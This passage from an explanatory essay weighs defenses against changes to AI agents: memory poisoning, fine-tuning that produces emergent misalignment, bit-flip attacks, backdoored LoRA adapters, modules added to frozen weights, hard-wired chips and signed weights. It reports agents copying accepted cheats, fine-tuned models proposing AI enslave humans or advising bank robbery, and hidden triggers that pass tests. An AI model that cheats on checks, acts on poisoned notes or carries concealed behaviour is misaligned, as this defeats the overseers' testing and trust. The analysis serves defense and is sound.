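In a version of the test without any attack, where the true answers came from outside, the stronger setting hid all of them, and accuracy fell from 86% to 4%. With this setting, an assistant that learns from emails and web pages would lose much of its usefulness. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of outside notes in each search result instead, but has not tested this.

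Other systems judge a note by both its origin and its content. *Forget to Improve* (2026) gives low trust to outside notes that look like instructions and admits other outside notes. In tests where agents shared memories, this cut the success rate of injected notes from more than 60% to 3%, with little change in task scores. But Karunanidhi's false statements did not look like instructions, so this check might well let them through.

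Judging notes by their content alone is risky, because an attacker can write a note to sound reliable. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) describes a system that scores each note's source and content separately and uses the lower score, so a confident tone can't make a note more trusted than its source. The system also tracks trust through intermediaries. When an agent summarizes a hostile web page, a simple record of origin would list the agent as the summary's source. The summary buttons that Microsoft found create a similar problem, because their instructions arrive as if the user had typed them.

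A stricter defense is to limit who may write to the memory. Making it read-only would stop poisoning, but it would also stop the kind of learning seen in Voyager and ReasoningBank. A compromise is to have a person approve new notes, but ReasoningBank writes notes after every task, so approving them all would take up much of the time the agent saves. Forcepoint proposes asking the user only about some notes, such as those that contradict an existing one, and treating notes about payments or security contacts with extra caution. Microsoft advises people to look through their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognize, though TechRadar doubts that many users will look.

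Even a defense that rarely acts can withhold useful notes. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four defenses on ordinary conversations with no attack. None caused a detectable loss of accuracy, though the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. Using all four together increased token use by 4.5%. One defense, in which a language model checked each note as it was retrieved, withheld at least one note on 14.9% of questions. A reviewer found no good reason for 48 of 50 sampled removals. The test did not measure the side effects of checking origins, because it treated every message as coming from the user and that check never blocked anything.

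Another approach, in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), is to trust notes less as they age. This limits how long a planted note can do harm, but it would also reduce trust in old notes that may still be correct, such as one about a user's allergy.

If the code and weights haven't changed, deleting the whole memory restores the original agent, much as a real restart restored the voting machine, but it also deletes everything useful the agent has learned. Zhang and colleagues point out that people can read an agent's notes and remove particular ones, which is much harder to do with weights. But to undo a poisoned note completely, someone has to find it and any later notes the agent based on it.

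In a team of agents, correcting a bad example in the record appears to be a weak substitute for deleting it, since 68% of agents copied a cheat after its acceptance was reversed. Vaid has not yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the spread. Warnings worked better when they came early. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record had already marked it as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see.

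## The same code with different weights, and weights fixed in silicon

Deleting an agent's notes restores the original agent, but a change to the weights, the W in F(W, m, x), is harder to undo. Developers usually change the weights by fine-tuning, which continues a finished model's training on a smaller set of examples and leaves the inference code the same.

### Trained to write insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for Python code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. According to Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of the misaligned answers praised Nazis, and others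 gave dangerous medical advice or proposed that AI should enslave humans.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control experiments that narrowed down the cause. In one, the training examples showed the assistant answering the same requests with secure code. In the other, the assistant gave the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither model became broadly misaligned in the original tests. The second result shows that the flawed code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model draws a conclusion about the assistant in the examples. Someone who slips flawed code to an unsuspecting user is probably malicious, while someone who gives it to a student on request need not be.

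The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that 500 different examples produced little misalignment and 6,000 produced a lot. Anyone who can upload that many examples to a fine-tuning service can make this kind of change without seeing the developer's code.

OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) wrote correct and incorrect answers to questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect answers in any of the fields made it misaligned, while fine-tuning it on correct ones did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones, so skimming the training data may not reveal the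 problem.

The researchers then compared the model's internal numbers before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks those numbers down into features, many of which match concepts people can recognize. One of the 2.1 million features, which they named "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. So GPT-4o already had this feature before fine-tuning, which may be why a narrow set of examples could change its behavior so much.

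### How much it varies

Later experiments on open models found rates similar to the original 20%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* measured 26.8% to 34.5% in a 2026 test of models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data, and *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found 16.67% to 35% in four models. The questions and graders differed, so the similarity may be partly coincidental.

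A larger comparison shows much more variation. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test questions from the same field as the training data. For each behavior, they calculated how much of the remaining room for deterioration the fine-tuning had used up:

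Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived users in 20% of its answers before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, Δ would be 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Averaged over all behaviors and datasets, Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Control models trained on good answers to the same prompts scored near zero.

The results at both extremes need some caution. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left one of its main pathways unchanged in 48 of its 64 layers, so its score may reflect the method more than the model's resistance.

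Fine-tuning on the insecure code that started this research produced a score of 0.00 on the original eight questions, averaged across Domingues and colleagues' models. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the original effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one version of Qwen, so the code may just work poorly on other models. But the same fine-tuning increased discrimination, with a Δ of 0.18, which the eight questions missed. Nobody can yet predict from a dataset's description how it will change a given model, and a clean result on a short list of questions is weak evidence that the model hasn't changed.

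### Changes that nobody trained

Weights can also change through a fault in the memory that holds them. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, caused real bit flips on an Nvidia A6000 graphics card, whereas the verification tool that searched collision-avoidance networks for dangerous ones only analyzed hypothetical flips. Flipping a single bit reduced the accuracy of each of five image-recognition models by 56% to 80%. The attacker had to be able to run programs on the same card as the victim, and the card's error correction had to be off.

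Nvidia advised its customers to switch error correction on. In August 2026 the same group published a stronger attack that works even with error correction on in four Nvidia workstation cards, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. Error correction usually detected the errors it could not fix, but in two cases it changed a value to a wrong one without reporting an error. The attack can also give an ordinary program full control of the host computer, including any code that only the operating system protects. The researchers say a complete fix requires new hardware. They found no bit flips in HBM, the type of memory in many data-center AI chips.

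These experiments damaged models at random or made them useless, which a user would probably notice. Fine-tuning is more worrying for an owner because the altered model still works well enough for people to trust it.

### Small additions to a frozen model

Domingues and colleagues did not retrain whole models. They trained adapters, small sets of extra weights that change what a fixed model does. The common type is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Much of a language model consists of large tables of weights, and LoRA adds to a table W the product of two much thinner ones:

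W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. Domingues and colleagues used a rank of 32, which gives B 32 columns and A 32 rows. Together, A and B contain 262,144 numbers, about 1.6% as many as W. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier work that produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter, which would have 8,192 numbers for a table of this size.

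The rank limits how much an adapter can change a model. If the rank were as large as the table's smaller dimension, BA could cancel W and replace it with any other weights. A low-rank adapter can't do that, but it doesn't have to if the desired behavior is already in the model.

People share adapters online, and a hostile one can pass ordinary tests. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) tries to identify, from their weights alone, adapters that behave normally until the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) instead adjusts a suspicious adapter to suppress the hidden behavior, which took under 20 seconds per adapter in its tests. Both assume a trusted base model that stays frozen, but freezing it does not prevent the attack.

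An addition to a model's weights can also be an exact program. In October 2026, Divyansh Agrawal built a working processor into the weights of Qwen 3.5 4B, a small model from Alibaba. Agrawal used a compiler to calculate the new weights directly from a description of the circuit, without training (*Qwenputer*, 2026).

The processor needed exact memory, which Agrawal built from a kind of layer that Qwen already has. Each of these layers keeps a table of numbers as it reads. At every token, it multiplies the whole table by a "gate" between 0 and 1, so old information fades, and then blends in new information. With a gate of 0.9, a stored 10 becomes 9 after one token and 8.1 after two. Agrawal set the gate to 1, so nothing fades, and set the strength of new writes to 1, so each write completely replaces one row. The table then works like ordinary computer memory.

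The processor has run 18 million instructions without an error, including programs written in C. On a test of multiplying large numbers, it raised Qwen's accuracy from 55% to 97.5%. An ordinary Python tool raised it to 100%, so the gain is not unusual. But the processor calculates without calling an outside program, so a gate that checks tool calls would have no call to check, though it could still check whatever the model tried to do with the answer.

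Strictly speaking, Agrawal did change the code, by adding a small driver that loads the processor's software and keeps its working steps out of Qwen's own layers. Qwen's original weights are intact, and the processor occupies 11 new layers in front of the original 32. Those layers use operations that Qwen's inference code already performs, so a flexible enough program could run them. Freezing the whole inference program before the modification would have blocked this version by keeping the driver out, but freezing it afterward, driver included, would not block much, because the C programs are data.

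In November 2026 Dimitris Papailiopoulos had an AI agent, Claude Code, do similar work on other small models. The agent ran a frozen model, looked for patterns in its mistakes, wrote a small module to fix one, and kept the module if scores went up. *Weight-Space Micromachines* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) reports that such modules raised Qwen3-0.6B-Base's score from 41% to 55% on a set of reasoning puzzles and from 13% to 35% on a test of following precise instructions. One module was a calculator, and another made the model refuse nearly all math questions.

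The modules are added alongside the model and don't change its original weights. A program written for the original model would not run them, so the inference code presumably had to be extended too. While a module is off, the model's output is identical to the original's, so a test that never activates the module will not detect it.

"The inference code is read-only" can mean very different things. A 700-line program written for one network would reject extra layers or modules. Many general-purpose programs instead read the network's layout from a file and build the network when they start. Freezing such a program still lets the layout change along with the weights, so it is much closer to freezing an interpreter.

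### A model in the wiring

The Canadian company Taalas has fixed both the code and the weights. Its HC1 chip, announced in February 2026, runs Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and has the model's weights built into its circuits. An ordinary AI chip keeps fetching weights from separate memory, which takes time and power. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas's co-founder Bajic says the chip produces 17,000 tokens per second for each user, almost ten times as fast as the best alternatives, while using a tenth of the power.

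Those figures come from the company's own tests, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, although its reporter got almost 16,000 tokens per second from the public demonstration. The chip has about 53 billion transistors, or fewer than seven for each of the model's 8 billion weights, even counting the transistors used for other functions.

Taalas chose this design for speed and cost, and Bajic does not present it as a safeguard. It is still the most complete example of read-only weights on the market. AMD, one of the main makers of AI chips, announced on August 6, 2026 that it would buy Taalas, subject to regulatory approval. In *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*, 박 (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24 that the deal closed on November 17 for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on certain conditions.

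The HC1's context store has to stay writable. It holds the numbers the chip has computed from the text so far, and without it the model could not process a question. The space for adapters also has to stay writable, because Taalas lets customers fine-tune the model with LoRA. The chip therefore computes F(W + BA, m, x), where F and W are fixed and B, A, m and x can change.

| Change | Does the chip prevent it? |
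|---|---|
| Retraining or editing the built-in weights | Yes |
| Flipping a bit of a built-in weight in memory | Yes, since these weights are part of the circuit |
| Loading a different model | Yes |
| Loading an adapter | No |
| Changing the instructions, documents or saved notes the model reads | No |
| Changing the software that gives the model tools | No |
| Sending a request to another machine, or replacing the chip | No |

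The adapter row matters most, because adapters allow many of the changes that the first row rules out. Domingues and colleagues did not test Llama 3.1 8B, but its larger relative Llama-3.3-70B had the second-highest score of their eight models, 0.306, and they changed it using only adapters. To keep the chip's behavior as close as possible to what the factory delivered, an owner would have to lock the adapter space as well. Prompt injection, poisoned notes, and the methods that make a frozen model carry out new computations through its text would still work as they do on any other hardware.

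A hard-wired model may also be only one part of a system. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that AMD wants to run Taalas chips alongside its ordinary graphics processors. If a fixed model passes difficult questions to a larger model with writable weights, the guarantee does not cover the larger model's answers.

### What was tested is what runs

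The best argument for freezing weights is emergent misalignment. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the researchers' questions before fine-tuning and about 20% afterwards. A safety test of the first version was therefore almost useless for predicting how the second would behave, even though both had the same design and probably ran on the same code. If the weights can't change, a test result continues to apply. A hospital could test a model for six months and know that the same weights would still be there in year five.

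Freezing the weights also prevents tampering and gradual drift, in which many small rounds of training add up to a change that nobody decided on. An AI agent can't retrain itself, whatever access it gains to the computer, and the developer can't quietly replace a model that customers rely on. These protections work even if nobody understands what the weights do.

To fit Llama onto the HC1, Taalas stored the model's weights with only three or six bits each, and Bajic acknowledges that this lowered the quality of the answers. Safety results for Meta's original release therefore may not hold for the chip, and its owner would have to repeat the tests on the chip itself, with any adapters loaded.

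A harder problem is that freezing the weights keeps every fault the tests missed. Dubiński and colleagues found that some models that seem safe in standard tests misbehave when a question resembles their training data. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

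Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a similar result. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the researchers asked for answers formatted as a Python string, the rate was 25%. A tester who used only the standard questions would have approved this model, and a factory could then have built the fault into every copy.

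With ordinary weights, the developer could at least try to remove the fault by retraining. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 good examples completely suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 examples and removed most of the misalignment, but the standard questions again revealed almost none of what remained. With the Python format, GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, compared with 0% for a model that had never seen the insecure code.

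On the HC1, a repair of this kind would have to come as an adapter, so an owner who locks the adapter space against hostile changes also gives up the only way to correct the model in place. Correcting it then requires a new chip, as it did for the voting machine with its program in read-only memory. Only two of the chip's more than 100 layers differ between models, and Taalas says it needs about two months to turn a new model into hardware. But someone still has to manufacture and install the chips, and until then the faulty ones either keep running or stand idle.

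The same delay applies to improvements. Llama 3.1 came out in mid-2024 and was already old when the HC1 appeared. heise online questions whether making new silicon for every model can pay off. It seems most likely to pay off where a small model does one job for years and nobody needs a better one.

### Signed weights

A digital signature gives some of the same protection without a special chip. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the weights file and signs it with a secret key. Before loading the file, the user's computer recalculates the fingerprint and checks it against the signature using the developer's public key. If anyone has changed even one weight, the fingerprints differ and the computer can refuse to load the file. Unlike weights fixed in a chip, signed weights can be repaired, because the developer can sign a corrected version and send it out the same day.

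The signature proves that the weights are the ones the developer signed, but not that they are safe. If Betley and colleagues had been a company releasing a product, they could have signed their misaligned model, and any computer that checked the signature would have accepted it as genuine. The same is true of the poisoned-recipe model. A signature is useful only if there is also some reason to trust what the developer signed, such as an outside test of that exact file.

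Signing the weights file also leaves risks that the chip avoids. A check made when the file loads will not detect a bit that flips in memory afterward, though repeating the check on the loaded weights could detect it. An old version with a known fault still has a valid signature, so the computer has to reject outdated versions as well as altered ones. Someone who steals the developer's signing key can also create a valid signature for any file.

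Adapters need their own signatures. If a computer checks the 8 billion weights of the base model and then loads an unsigned adapter from a website, an attacker can use the adapter to change the model's behavior without changing the weights that were checked. Requiring a signature on every adapter would prevent this, but customers who fine-tune their own models would then need either a signing key or the developer's approval for each new adapter. Customers who use a model over the internet can't see which weights were loaded, because only the company running the model can see that.
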